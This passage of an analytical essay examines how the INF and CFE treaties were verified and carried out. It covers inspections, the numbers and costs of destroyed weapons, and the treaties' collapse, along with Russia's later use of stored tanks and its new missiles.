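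The other signatories considered the second problem a breach. By the time the Soviet Union handed over its data in November 1990, it had assigned 6,289 tanks, armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) and other items inside the treaty area to naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces, and it treated them as outside the limits. Coastal defence alone had more tanks than some European armies. If the other states had accepted this, any government could have avoided its ceiling by reclassifying army divisions as naval units.

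The United States and several other countries suspended ratification. Lunev writes in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, said he would agree to disarm the disputed units only over his dead body. Gorbachev nevertheless sent the chief of the general staff to Washington in May 1991 with orders to settle the matter.

The two sides reached an agreement on 1 June. On 14 June, Moscow issued the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), accepting limits on the equipment these forces could keep in the treaty area.

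| Force | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | – | 1,701 | – | 1,701 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 | 5,439 |

The total is lower than 6,289, probably because the statement's limits did not cover civil defence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the limits equalled the numbers the Soviet Union had declared for the day it signed the treaty, so these forces could keep what they had but not add to it.

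The Soviet Union also had to remove 1,492 items of naval equipment from the treaty area and destroy them. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union would now comply with the treaty's limits "in practice" (Hansard, 1991), wording that let Moscow avoid conceding the legal point.

Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, alleges that an American official suggested moving the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry, whose forces were partly exempt, and that the Soviet Union and Russia did so on a large scale. He cites the treaty for the exemption but offers no document to support his account of the conversation. The published settlement instead left the naval units' equipment where it was and limited it.

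### "Sufficient visible evidence"

In another document of 14 June, the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals. Almost half were artillery pieces. The total was less than 30 percent of what the Soviet Union had moved, and it could legally keep the rest.

The other states had no right to inspect this work. Moscow promised only "sufficient visible evidence" that it had destroyed or converted the weapons. Western governments probably accepted this because the treaty gave them no rights east of the Urals, and they had no other way to get any of the equipment destroyed.

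Russia made little progress in 1992 and 1993 and only slightly more in the next two years. In January 1995 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress of "serious concern" about both the pace of destruction and the proof that it had happened. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko asked for three more years because of the cost, and argued that the weather had already made the weapons harmless.

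Russia missed the deadline with about 9,000 items left, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but it had destroyed or converted the roughly 1,500 naval items. The naval obligation was legally binding, while the larger pledge was only a political commitment. The difference in size may also explain why Russia met only the naval obligation.

The settlement of May 1996 extended the deadline to 2000 and accepted leaving weapons to decay outdoors, with their hatches open, as part of the proof of destruction. It also required visits by foreign experts and documents from Russia. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* reported that all the signatories were said to be satisfied.

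Open hatches provided some evidence, because they let rain into the engine and turret, causing damage an expert could see. But the experts would see only what Russia showed them. They had no agreed list of serial numbers for the equipment in the east, so they could not tell whether a rusting tank had been in good condition or already a wreck in 1991. Russia could have met its quota with its worst tanks and kept better ones under cover.

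Kharchenko also assumed that a neglected tank could not be repaired. Russia's later use of stored tanks in Ukraine suggests that at least some could be.

### Declared-site and challenge inspections

Inside the treaty area, CFE inspectors could visit a state's declared units and depots and compare the weapons there with its latest data. They could also request a "challenge" inspection of an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. The state could refuse, but then had to give reasonable assurance that the area contained no treaty-limited equipment.

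Before the CFE Treaty was signed, two American analysts studied how many declared-site inspections NATO would need. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (Strait and Sicherman, catalogued much later, as 2008) found that the number depended on political choices. Governments had to decide how large a violation would matter militarily, how likely they wanted to be to catch it, and how much risk of a false accusation they would accept. More inspections also meant that NATO's own members would have to accept more intrusion in return.

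After the reductions, inspectors could visit 20 percent of a state's declared units. A state hiding extra tanks at one unit would have had an 80 percent chance of avoiding a visit there. If it had spread them over ten units, the chance that inspectors would miss all ten would have been only about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power). It would therefore have done better to keep the extra tanks together or put them somewhere it had not declared.

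Inspectors made little use of their right to look in undeclared places. Figures from the Federation of American Scientists show that American-led teams carried out 116 declared-site inspections between July 1992 and March 1996, but only 16 challenge inspections.

According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, states had carried out more than 2,300 CFE inspections by late 1995. Local officials occasionally denied inspectors full access. But states' own declarations revealed many of the largest problems. Belarus exceeded its limits by 945 items, and Azerbaijan by 738 after declaring no reduction liability. By its own data, Russia was more than 4,800 items over the limits for active units on the treaty's northern and southern flanks.

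Another gap appeared when the Soviet Union broke up. The eight successor states in the treaty together had to make the reductions the Soviet Union would have made, but they fell almost 2,800 items short. Inspectors could have confirmed every reduction these states announced and still missed the shortfall, which became clear only when officials added up the national figures.

### What inspectors could detect

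The inspections worked best at sites a country had declared. They made it risky to keep an extra SS-20 at a listed base, reopen a closed one or send a banned missile out through the gates at Votkinsk. Inspectors could not find a missile at an unlisted depot, and a CFE challenge inspection was useful only if the inspecting country already had an idea where to look. Governments had to rely on satellites, informants and other intelligence for such leads.

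Three armies had operated the undeclared SS-23s for years, and according to Hyde American intelligence had not suspected it. This weakens an argument that supporters of the INF Treaty could make, that a secret missile force would be hard to hide for long because it needs launchers, crews, training and maintenance. But 72 shorter-range missiles did not change the balance of power in Europe, and a force large enough to do so would have been much harder to conceal.

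INF inspections were also temporary. They ended on 31 May 2001 (State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001), although the treaty's ban had no expiry date. According to Ford, Russia was secretly developing a banned cruise missile by about the mid-2000s. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if their INF rights had continued, because they were there to look for ballistic missiles.

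## Numbers, pace and cost

The parties kept detailed totals for declared weapons, but inspectors could not find undeclared ones. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles at twelve sites in three years. CFE states removed about 47,000 weapons from their counts by November 1995, though other published totals reach 65,000 because they measure different things.

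### Missiles by type and year

The table shows how many missiles each side destroyed in each treaty year (1 June to 31 May). It combines figures from the Federation of American Scientists with the chronology in Harahan's history.

| Missile | 1988–89 | 1989–90 | 1990–91 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 192 | 262 | 200 | 654 |
| SS-4 | 72 (estimate) | 77 (estimate) | 0 | 149 |
| SS-5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
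| SSC-X-4 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| SS-12 | 600 | 118 | 0 | 718 |
| SS-23 | 0 | 239 | 0 | 239 |
| **Soviet total** | 945 | 701 | 200 | 1,846 |
| Pershing II | 34 | 72 | 128 | 234 |
| BGM-109G | 130 | 90 | 223 | 443 |
| Pershing IA | 160 (estimate) | 9 (estimate) | 0 | 169 |
| **American total** | 324 | 171 | 351 | 846 |

The estimates correct an error in the published tables, which list every SS-4 and Pershing IA as destroyed by the end of May 1989. The last Pershing IA burned on 6 July 1989, and Soviet crews cut up the last SS-4 on 22 May 1990. The published first-year figures add up to 1,022 Soviet and 333 American missiles, but Harahan's chronology gives 945 and 324. The estimates assume that the whole difference comes from these two types.

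The Soviet Union destroyed half of its INF missiles in the first year, mostly SS-12s, and only 11 percent in the third. The United States destroyed 41 percent of its own in the third year.

### The INF deadlines

Both sides met the 18-month deadline of 30 November 1989 for eliminating their shorter-range missiles. The United States finished almost five months early. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-12 on 25 July and its last SS-23 on 27 October.

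The two countries finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles with less time to spare. The INF treaty required them to eliminate these missiles 15 days before the end of its three-year elimination period. The United States cut up its last cruise missile on 1 May 1991 and burned its last Pershing II on 6 May. The Soviet Union blew up its last SS-20s on 12 May and destroyed the last launchers at Sarny on 28 May, three days before the final deadline.

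The treaty also set an interim limit on launchers. By the end of the 29th month, at the start of November 1990, each side's deployed launchers could carry no more than 171 warheads in total. Each SS-20 counted as three warheads, so the Soviet Union could keep at most 57 SS-20 launchers in service. A separate limit allowed each side no more than 180 warheads on deployed missiles.

Harahan explains that the negotiators wanted the two sides to be equal in the final months. Without a limit to ensure this, one side could have kept most of its force in service until the last few weeks, after the other had given up its own.

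### How many missiles each team watched

OSIA sent 129 inspection teams to the Soviet elimination sites, an average of 14 missiles per team. Another 64 OSIA teams escorted Soviet inspectors at the American sites, an average of 13 missiles per team.

Richter gives an average of ten days a visit, so the 129 American teams spent roughly 1,290 days at Soviet sites over 1,095 days. On a typical day, at least one team was therefore at work there. With ten inspectors per team, this comes to about seven days of one inspector's time per missile, including time spent on launchers and other equipment.

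The number of missiles destroyed per inspection visit depended on the method of destruction. Soviet inspectors made 17 visits to Davis-Monthan to watch the Air Force cut up 443 cruise missiles, or 26 per visit. They sent 29 teams to Longhorn, where the Army burned motors one stage at a time. Longhorn would have averaged only 14 missiles per visit even if it had handled every Pershing, and some went to Pueblo.

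### Three totals for the CFE Treaty

The table compares the reductions Wallner reports with the fall in the number of weapons that states declared in the treaty area. The fall is calculated from national figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Both columns cover July 1992 to November 1995.

| Category | Weapons reduced | Fall in declared holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 18,295 | 22,174 |
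| ACVs | 17,435 | 26,203 |
| Artillery pieces | 9,349 | 12,495 |
| Combat aircraft | 2,096 | 3,494 |
| Attack helicopters | 249 | 488 |
| Total | 47,424 | 64,854 |

The 47,424 reductions were 95 percent of what the treaty required. Holdings fell by at least 17,000 more than the reductions because states also withdrew weapons from Europe and exported some. American holdings, for example, fell by 8,128, of which the United States scrapped 643 and gave 2,810 to allies. It must have removed the rest, more than half, in other ways, mainly by taking weapons home with departing troops.

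In May 1996 the CFE states announced a third total, of more than 58,000 reductions. Some of the increase came from states that had missed the deadline. Other states, including Poland and Romania, kept scrapping weapons they no longer needed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But a rise of more than 10,000 in six months would have required a much faster pace than before, so the later total probably also includes voluntary reductions from before the deadline that Wallner's figure leaves out.

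States reported the reduction totals themselves, and inspectors did not confirm every reduction. GAO (1993) found that American inspectors had seen 94 percent of the equipment that the former Warsaw Pact states reduced in the first year. One state claimed to have destroyed 60 tanks but properly showed NATO inspectors the remains of only 39. Another sent two notices too late, so NATO could not confirm the reduction of 20 tanks and 42 artillery pieces.

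### The pace of the reductions

CFE states reduced an average of 39 weapons a day between July 1992 and November 1995. The two INF parties destroyed an average of 2.5 missiles a day, or about seven items a day counting launchers and other equipment. More countries were doing the work under CFE, and they did not have to wait for inspectors.

States had to complete 25 percent of their reductions by mid-November 1993 and 60 percent by mid-November 1994. The former Warsaw Pact states needed to reduce 8,924 weapons by the first deadline, but by mid-February 1993 they had reported only 1,437. They reduced another 1,780 in the next three months and 3,106 in the three months after that.

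As a group, they met the first target, but GAO warned in December 1993 that they would miss the later ones unless they sped up again. By November 1994, all the CFE states together had completed more than 70 percent of their reductions, above the required 60 percent. By the end of March 1995, NATO countries had completed 90 percent of theirs and Eastern countries 70 percent.

NATO's inspection effort was comparable to the American one under the INF Treaty. By mid-July 1993, NATO countries had carried out 264 reduction inspections and the Eastern states had reduced between 3,200 and 6,300 weapons, or 12 to 24 per inspection. Some inspections covered the same weapons before and after destruction.

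OSIA counted 142 American-led reduction inspections over the whole period, more than the 110 missions that produced four ambiguities. The difference is probably because a team could make several inspections on one trip.

### Who finished late

Both groups of states were below their collective ceilings by November 1995, but several countries had not met their own obligations.

| State | What remained | Main reason |
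|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 548 tanks, 446 ACVs and 88 aircraft when it suspended work in 1995 | Cost |
| Ukraine | Equipment belonging to naval units | Dispute with Russia over dividing the Black Sea Fleet |
| Russia | Equipment belonging to naval units, and about 9,000 weapons east of the Urals | The same dispute, and cost |
| Armenia | 65 ACVs too many | War with Azerbaijan |
| Azerbaijan | 615 ACVs and 58 artillery pieces too many, plus some tanks | War with Armenia; no declared reduction liability |

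Whether Russia had met its obligations inside the treaty area depended on who owned the Black Sea Fleet's equipment. According to Wallner, Russia had completed its required reductions if this equipment did not count, but if it did, both Russia and Ukraine were over their ceilings.

In the Caucasus, governments could not agree on what they owned. Departing Russian troops had left behind equipment fit only for scrap, and armed groups outside government control held some of the rest. *Reduction Years* shows that the gap between the old Soviet liability and what the successor states had accepted shrank from 1,789 tanks in December 1992 to 539 in November 1994. Over the same period, the gap for ACVs grew from 819 to 1,394.

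### What set the pace

The methods of destruction were not the main limit on the Soviet INF programme. The Soviet Union destroyed all 957 of its SS-12s and SS-23s at Saryozek in 15 months, about two a day, including all 239 SS-23s in less than five months. It then took a year to destroy its last 200 SS-20s. It could probably have blown them up much faster, but it had no treaty reason to give them up early.

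Transport mattered more for the United States. It had to withdraw its deployed missiles from Europe as complete units, such as a Pershing battery, and get them to an elimination site within 25 days. The Federation of American Scientists says this is why American eliminations came in bursts. Weather interrupted the burns at Pueblo, but by mid-April 1991 the United States had destroyed 95.5 percent of its missiles.

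There is little sign that inspectors slowed the INF programme, even though neither side could destroy a missile without them. Soviet officials scheduled almost continuous work for the first two years, and OSIA kept sending teams.

OSIA's first 40 or so staff arrived in February 1988, less than five months before inspections began. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) found that for future treaties, trained inspectors, escorts and linguists would need to be identified and hired four to six months before the treaty took effect.

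For CFE states, the main limits were money and organisation. The Defense Department paid its contractors in Italy about $1 million extra to finish cutting up old tanks two months earlier, so spending more could speed up the work.

The extra payment was probably unnecessary. Under the official American and NATO reading of the treaty, the United States could meet its whole obligation by giving weapons to allies. Government lawyers worried about an obscure alternative reading that would have required the country to destroy nearly 500 tanks by November 1993. According to GAO, no other state put forward this reading.

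In the East, the pace rose by about three-quarters in the three months after the Joint Consultative Group (JCG) approved simpler cuts in May 1993. The new rules probably helped, but they can't account for all of the increase because the pace had already been rising.

### The cost of the INF Treaty

Early American estimates put the cost of INF inspections and escorts at more than $120 million a year. Spending $120 million in each of the three years of elimination would have come to about $134,000 for each of the 2,692 missiles destroyed, but that money would also have covered the baseline visits, the short-notice inspections and the monitoring at Votkinsk.

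The cost is hard to establish. GAO reported in 1991 that agencies did not always record treaty spending separately and that their figures left out the salaries of full-time military staff. OSIA's staff grew from 241 in 1990 to 517 in 1991, but this is a poor guide to cost because the agency was by then preparing for several other treaties.

The destroyed weapons had cost far more. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) put American spending up to 1987 at $2.6 billion on the Pershing II and $3.45 billion on the ground-launched cruise missile.

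American inspectors did much of their work early, making 244 INF inspections of all kinds in the first year, 102 in the second and 75 in the third. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, describes this as the usual pattern, with most of the money spent between a treaty's signature and a few years after it takes effect. Portal monitoring was an exception because it required a permanent staff, and Krass notes that it fell out of favour in later agreements as its cost became clearer.

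### What the CFE Treaty cost the United States

GAO estimated that American agencies would spend $134.4 million on the CFE Treaty in the fiscal years 1992 to 1994.

| Activity | Cost (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Programme management | 38.2 |
| Inspections and escorts | 33.2 |
| Transfers to allies and destruction | 26.4 |
| Data systems | 14.5 |
| Preparation and training | 9.2 |
| Policy and negotiation | 8.4 |
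| Other, including verification technology | 4.5 |

OSIA accounted for $54.4 million of the total. The agencies had reported about $96 million, and GAO added more than $38 million that they had left out, mostly for staff. The CIA gave no figures, so the full cost was higher.

The United States spent only about $5.5 million destroying its own weapons. Almost all the rest of the destruction and transfer budget was spent on moving equipment to allies.

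GAO thought the government could have spent less on inspections, because flying teams on military aircraft cost about $3 million more in the first year than commercial tickets would have. Officials argued that booking commercial flights ahead could reveal a surprise visit. OSIA disagreed, because the host would still not know which site the team had chosen. Krass comments that nobody would have objected to spending $3 million in 1988, when Europe was still full of weapons.

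The treaty cost less than expected. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) had forecast one-off costs of $105 million to $780 million, plus $25 million to $100 million a year. Even the lowest figures would have totaled $180 million over three years.

The comparison is rough because the forecast predated the final treaty and spread some one-off costs over a longer period. Still, it fits Krass's finding that on-site inspection consistently cost less than predicted. According to the same forecast, the CFE Treaty and the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons would together save the United States at least $9 billion a year by allowing it to maintain smaller forces.

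### The price of scrapping a tank

The available prices suggest that destroying a tank or armoured vehicle cost several thousand dollars.

| Country | What the money covered | Total cost | Cost per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 643 old tanks and howitzers, destroyed in 1993 | About $5.5 million | About $8,600 |
| Germany | All reductions, completed in 1995 | More than 100 million DM | At least 7,300 DM |
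| Russia | About 5,500 tanks and ACVs still to be reduced east of the Urals in 1995 | About 30 million DM | About 5,500 DM |

Without the payment for faster work, the American price would have been about $7,000. The German figure is the bill divided by the whole fall in the country's holdings, 13,701 weapons. Germany exported some of these, so it spent more than 7,300 DM (about $5,100 in 1995) on each weapon it destroyed. Russia claimed about $3,800 per vehicle while asking for more time, so it had a reason to set the figure high.

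The American tanks were cut up, and few comparable prices are available for other methods. The Federation of American Scientists calls Poland's wrecking ball cheap but gives no figures.

Selling the scrap could cover the cost of destruction, as it did in Spain. But governments had to pay for labour and transport before they could sell the metal, which was difficult for those short of cash.

### Poorer states

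The Soviet successor states had to pay for reductions while coping with high inflation and the shift to market economies. After suspending its reductions, Belarus said it expected financial help from the West. It resumed them in October 1995, after the German foreign minister had promised support and the first technical assistance had arrived, but too late to meet the November deadline.

Countries spent money on treaty notices as well as on destruction. Many of the Soviet Union's arms control experts had stayed in Russia, and some of the new states had no diplomats in Western Europe to deliver their notices, so they sent them by fax or through Moscow or American embassies. The United States decided to give six of the new states computers, software and training, at a total cost of about $300,000.

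Poorer states also had less chance to check on others. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had carried out no inspections of their own by November 1995. By then, however, 165 Eastern inspectors had joined inspections led by NATO countries.

The May 1996 settlement on the weapons beyond the Urals took Russia's shortage of money into account. It allowed Russia to substitute other reductions if it could not meet its commitments despite good intentions, depending on the funds available. Wallner calls this new in arms control.

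## What remained after both treaties ended

Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty in December 2007 and left it in November 2023. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. After that, the former parties could legally replace the weapons they had destroyed. The weapons that inspectors had seen destroyed did not return, but Russia brought stored tanks and rocket launchers back into use for its war in Ukraine, and both Russia and the United States deployed new missiles.

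### The adaptation that never took effect

The CFE Treaty still counted former Warsaw Pact members in the Eastern group after they joined NATO. It also had no provision for new countries to join the treaty.

In 1999, the parties signed an Adaptation Agreement in Istanbul to update the CFE Treaty. All of them had to ratify it for it to take effect. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did, and Ukraine never completed the last formal step, according to *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023).

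The United States and its allies held back from ratifying because Russian forces were still in Georgia and Moldova. Russia had promised at Istanbul to withdraw them, but insisted that ratification should not depend on this promise. According to a timeline by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, Russia removed the equipment limited by the treaty from Moldova but left soldiers and ammunition behind, so it had only partly kept its promise.

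The two sides also disagreed about the flank limits, which capped the weapons Russia could keep in the north and south of its territory. Russia had exceeded them in the Caucasus since 1994, when it went to war in Chechnya. In 2002 it presented data showing that it was back within the adapted treaty's flank limits, but those limits were not yet in force.

### Russia's suspension in 2007

Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending the CFE treaty on 13 July 2007, and the suspension took effect 150 days after the other states received notice. In an explanation attached to *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (Loshchinin, 2007), the Russian foreign ministry called the treaty "hopelessly outdated". It blamed the West for blocking the treaty's adaptation and argued that the flank limits hampered Russia's fight against terrorism. It also complained that some new NATO members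 had not joined the treaty and that the enlarged alliance had exceeded the ceilings set for NATO in 1990.

The last complaint was plausible. In 1995, NATO and the six former Eastern-group states that had joined it by 2007 together held 20,992 tanks, 31,745 armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) and 21,661 artillery pieces, 5 to 8 percent above the ceilings. Their holdings in 2007 may have been lower, since several of the six had kept scrapping weapons. The excess did not breach the treaty, because it still placed the six states in the Eastern group.

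Suspension freed Russia from all the numerical limits. It also ended Russian data exchanges and inspections, which NATO (2007) called central to the treaty's role. Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group (JCG) until 2015. In 2011, the United States stopped carrying out some of its obligations towards Russia but continued to apply the treaty with the other parties.

### Withdrawal and the NATO suspensions

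Putin began Russia's formal withdrawal from the CFE treaty in May 2023, and it took effect on 7 November. Zhdanova (2023) gave Russia's reasons to a security forum in Vienna in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*. She repeated the complaints of 2007 and called Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's pending entry "the last straw". The Russian foreign ministry also held NATO directly responsible for the conflict in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

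The NATO parties announced their own suspension the same day. NATO argued that its members could not keep observing the treaty while Russia did not. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, Sullivan (2023) based the US decision on a fundamental change of circumstances. The United States suspended its obligations towards every other party, including its allies, from 7 December. Sullivan said this would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises.

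Zhdanova replied that NATO governments had called Russia's suspension illegal in 2007 because the treaty did not mention suspension, and were now suspending it themselves. The point about consistency was fair, but the circumstances were different. All the parties still belonged to the treaty in 2007, while in 2023 Russia had left it and was at war with Ukraine, another party.

Russia's departure changed little in practice because Russia had ignored the limits for 16 years. The NATO suspensions probably reduced transparency more. That spring, Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg quoted by Rosa Hernández, had pointed out that the 29 remaining parties still exchanged information and inspected each other's forces. One of those parties was Belarus, Russia's closest ally, although Poland had already stopped applying parts of the treaty to it.

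### How far below the ceilings

The table combines the holdings that both groups declared in 1990 and 1995. The last two columns show how far each group was below its ceiling in November 1995, calculated from figures published by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Category | Both groups, 1990 | Both groups, 1995 | Fall | NATO below ceiling | East below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 58,282 | 33,217 | 43% | 29% | 5% |
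| ACVs | 77,402 | 51,349 | 34% | 25% | 4% |
| Artillery pieces | 47,573 | 33,324 | 30% | 26% | 8% |
| Combat aircraft | 14,311 | 10,174 | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Attack helicopters | 3,437 | 2,749 | 20% | 36% | 27% |

States kept destroying weapons after 1995. Rosa Hernández puts the number eliminated over the life of the treaty at more than 72,000, compared with the 58,000 announced in 1996. According to SIPRI, Russia and Kazakhstan finished destroying their remaining excess tanks in mid-2003. SIPRI is probably referring to the Soviet pledge on weapons beyond the Urals. If so, they finished three years after the extended deadline.

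There is no comparable total for the early 2020s. Russia had the largest forces in Europe but had stopped reporting its holdings in 2007. Outsiders have had to estimate its reserves from satellite images, as they did before the treaty.

### Tanks and rocket launchers from storage

Some of the depots Russia took equipment from for the war in Ukraine are in Siberia, outside the area the CFE Treaty covered. Militarnyi's *Russia Replenishes Military Equipment Stocks* (2026) reports that the 349th Central Tank Storage Base, in the Altai region, was almost empty by August 2024. An arsenal near Irkutsk, which had stored Grad, Uragan and Smerch rocket launchers before the invasion, was half empty by that autumn.

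Satellite images cannot show whether a particular tank at the Altai base was among those the Soviet Union moved east before it signed the treaty, and inspectors never had the right to count the weapons there.

The best recent count of the remaining tanks comes from an open-source analyst who publishes as Jompy. In June 2026 Jompy identified 2,088 at nine sites, according to Lrytas' *Analitiko kirtis Maskvai* (2026), a Lithuanian news report. The analyst then subtracted two groups:

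- 440 T-64s, because Russia uses very few of this Ukrainian-designed tank and has trouble getting parts for it
- 50 unidentified tanks at a base that serves as a stop on the way to the front

That left 1,598 tanks, mostly T-54s, T-55s, T-62s, and early versions of the T-72 and T-80. This figure probably overstates the number of usable tanks, because it counts every tank as potentially fit for service. Overhead images can show a hull and turret but not the state of the engine, and they miss tanks parked under a roof.

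Stored tanks were valuable to Russia because they still had the parts that the CFE rules required crews to destroy, such as the turret ring and gun mount. With those parts intact, a workshop could replace a seized engine or perished seals, fit newer sights and send the tank to the front. Weather had ruined some tanks, but Russia found enough repairable ones to empty whole depots.

### The depots fill up again

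Russia was restocking several of these bases by late 2026. Mark Krutov, a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, compared images of the Altai base from September 2025 and December 2026 and found up to 300 more tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. The Irkutsk arsenal also had many more rocket launchers than in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Nearly Empty Military Depots Are Filling Up Again*.

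InternetUA's *Росія накопичує танки та бронетехніку поблизу кордонів НАТО* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Krutov's earlier findings, suggests that the Altai base holds refurbished T-72B3Ms and BMP-2s. It also describes new T-90M tanks and BTR-82A personnel carriers at a base in Buy, about 500 kilometres from Latvia and Estonia. Buy is west of the Urals, so under the CFE Treaty Russia would have had to report these vehicles, and foreign inspectors could have counted them there.

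The images are a poor guide to how fast Russia is building tanks. The count rose by 300 vehicles in 15 months, or about 20 a month, but it covers only one base and mixes tanks with infantry fighting vehicles, and new vehicles with repaired ones. It also leaves out vehicles that went straight to the army. InternetUA reports that Uralvagonzavod, Russia's main tank manufacturer, has been expanding its capacity to build T-90Ms.

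Stocks can also grow because the army loses fewer vehicles. Drones have made massed tank attacks more dangerous, and Russian commanders increasingly use infantry and small mobile groups instead. Axe (2026), in *Russia Is Stockpiling Armored Vehicles*, writes that Russia has kept most of its vehicles out of the fighting in Ukraine while increasing production, and now has more of them than five years ago. That is hard to reconcile with the emptied depots unless he means working vehicles, since a few hundred new arrivals at each base would not replace the old reserve.

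Ammunition output is better documented. According to UNITED24 Media, Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimates that Russia made about seven million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025. About 500,000 of these were rockets for the types of launcher stored at Irkutsk. The CFE Treaty never limited ammunition.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The United States accused Russia of developing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and published their finding in 2014, but did not release the missile's name until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

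Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how he thought Russia had disguised the 9M729 programme. The INF treaty allowed a side to test a sea-launched or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 from such a launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

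Russia denied this. It said the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for its short-range Iskander-M system and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range in September 2017. In turn, it complained that American Mk-41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

The two governments discussed the dispute in the treaty's Special Verification Commission in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve it. At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, if the United States gave a similar demonstration in Romania. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure.

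Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. Russia said the missile was longer than an earlier model because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. NATO governments stayed away, and American officials said that the canister could not show how far the missile flew.

This objection was sound, because a cruise missile's range also depends on its engine and fuel supply. A proper inspection would have revealed more than the display did, but it might not have ended the argument, because each government had already publicly committed to a different answer.

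The United States and Russia suspended the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed six months later when the American withdrawal took effect. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) held Russia solely responsible. Zhdanova later blamed the United States for the destruction of arms control agreements, including the INF Treaty.

Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, told senators in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. He was more worried that leaving it unanswered could undermine other arms control agreements.

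### New missiles on both sides

After the INF Treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States deployed them there. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin offered to let the other side check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russia could inspect the launchers in Romania and Poland. American officials were willing to discuss such measures in early 2022, but ended the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

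On 4 August 2025, Russia dropped its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. The foreign ministry said the conditions for it had disappeared, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*. The ministry pointed to American deployments in several regions. The table shows the main weapons on both sides in September 2025, as described in Liang (2025), *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

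| Weapon | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 9M729 cruise missile | Russia | Four battalions reported in 2019, possibly a fifth since |
| Oreshnik ballistic missile | Russia | Fired at Ukraine in November 2024; in serial production; deployment in Belarus planned for 2026 |
| Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | United States | Sent to the Philippines and Australia for exercises; Germany interested in buying it |
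| Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon | United States | First sent abroad in July 2025, to Australia |
| Precision Strike Missile | United States | Tested beyond 499 kilometres in October 2021 |

The American army fires the Precision Strike Missile from HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russia noted in its statement that the test would have made every HIMARS launcher illegal under the INF Treaty, because the treaty treated all launchers of one model alike.

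None of these weapons is a rebuilt INF missile, but the BGM-109G that technicians sawed in half at Davis-Monthan was a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk. The treaty did not cover missiles at sea, so the US Navy kept its own Tomahawks and continued to develop them. When the treaty ended, the Army needed a new launcher but could use an existing cruise missile.

### Lower forces or unwanted weapons?

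The INF Treaty provides the best evidence that destruction had a lasting effect. From May 1991 until Russia deployed the 9M729, apparently in December 2016, neither country had an operational ground-launched missile of the banned ranges. Russia needed about a decade to develop and test the new missile. If it had stored its SS-20s instead of destroying them, it might have been able to redeploy some much sooner.

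The INF Treaty's ban on production and testing also mattered, because without it either side could have built replacements in the 1990s. But a ban alone would have left more than 2,600 missiles in existence, and a government could have broken the treaty without building any new ones.

The effect of the CFE Treaty's rules is harder to separate from the effect of the end of the Cold War. NATO's holdings in 1995 were 27 percent below its combined ceilings, so most of its members were keeping fewer weapons than the treaty allowed. Canada had withdrawn its last tanks from Europe. Russia, Poland and Ukraine removed more weapons than the treaty required because they wanted to save money, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Many of these weapons would have left service without any treaty.

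An army does not necessarily destroy tanks it no longer wants, because leaving them in the open can be cheaper in the short run than scrapping them. After 2022, Russia badly needed many of the weapons stored beyond the Urals that it had little use for in 1995.

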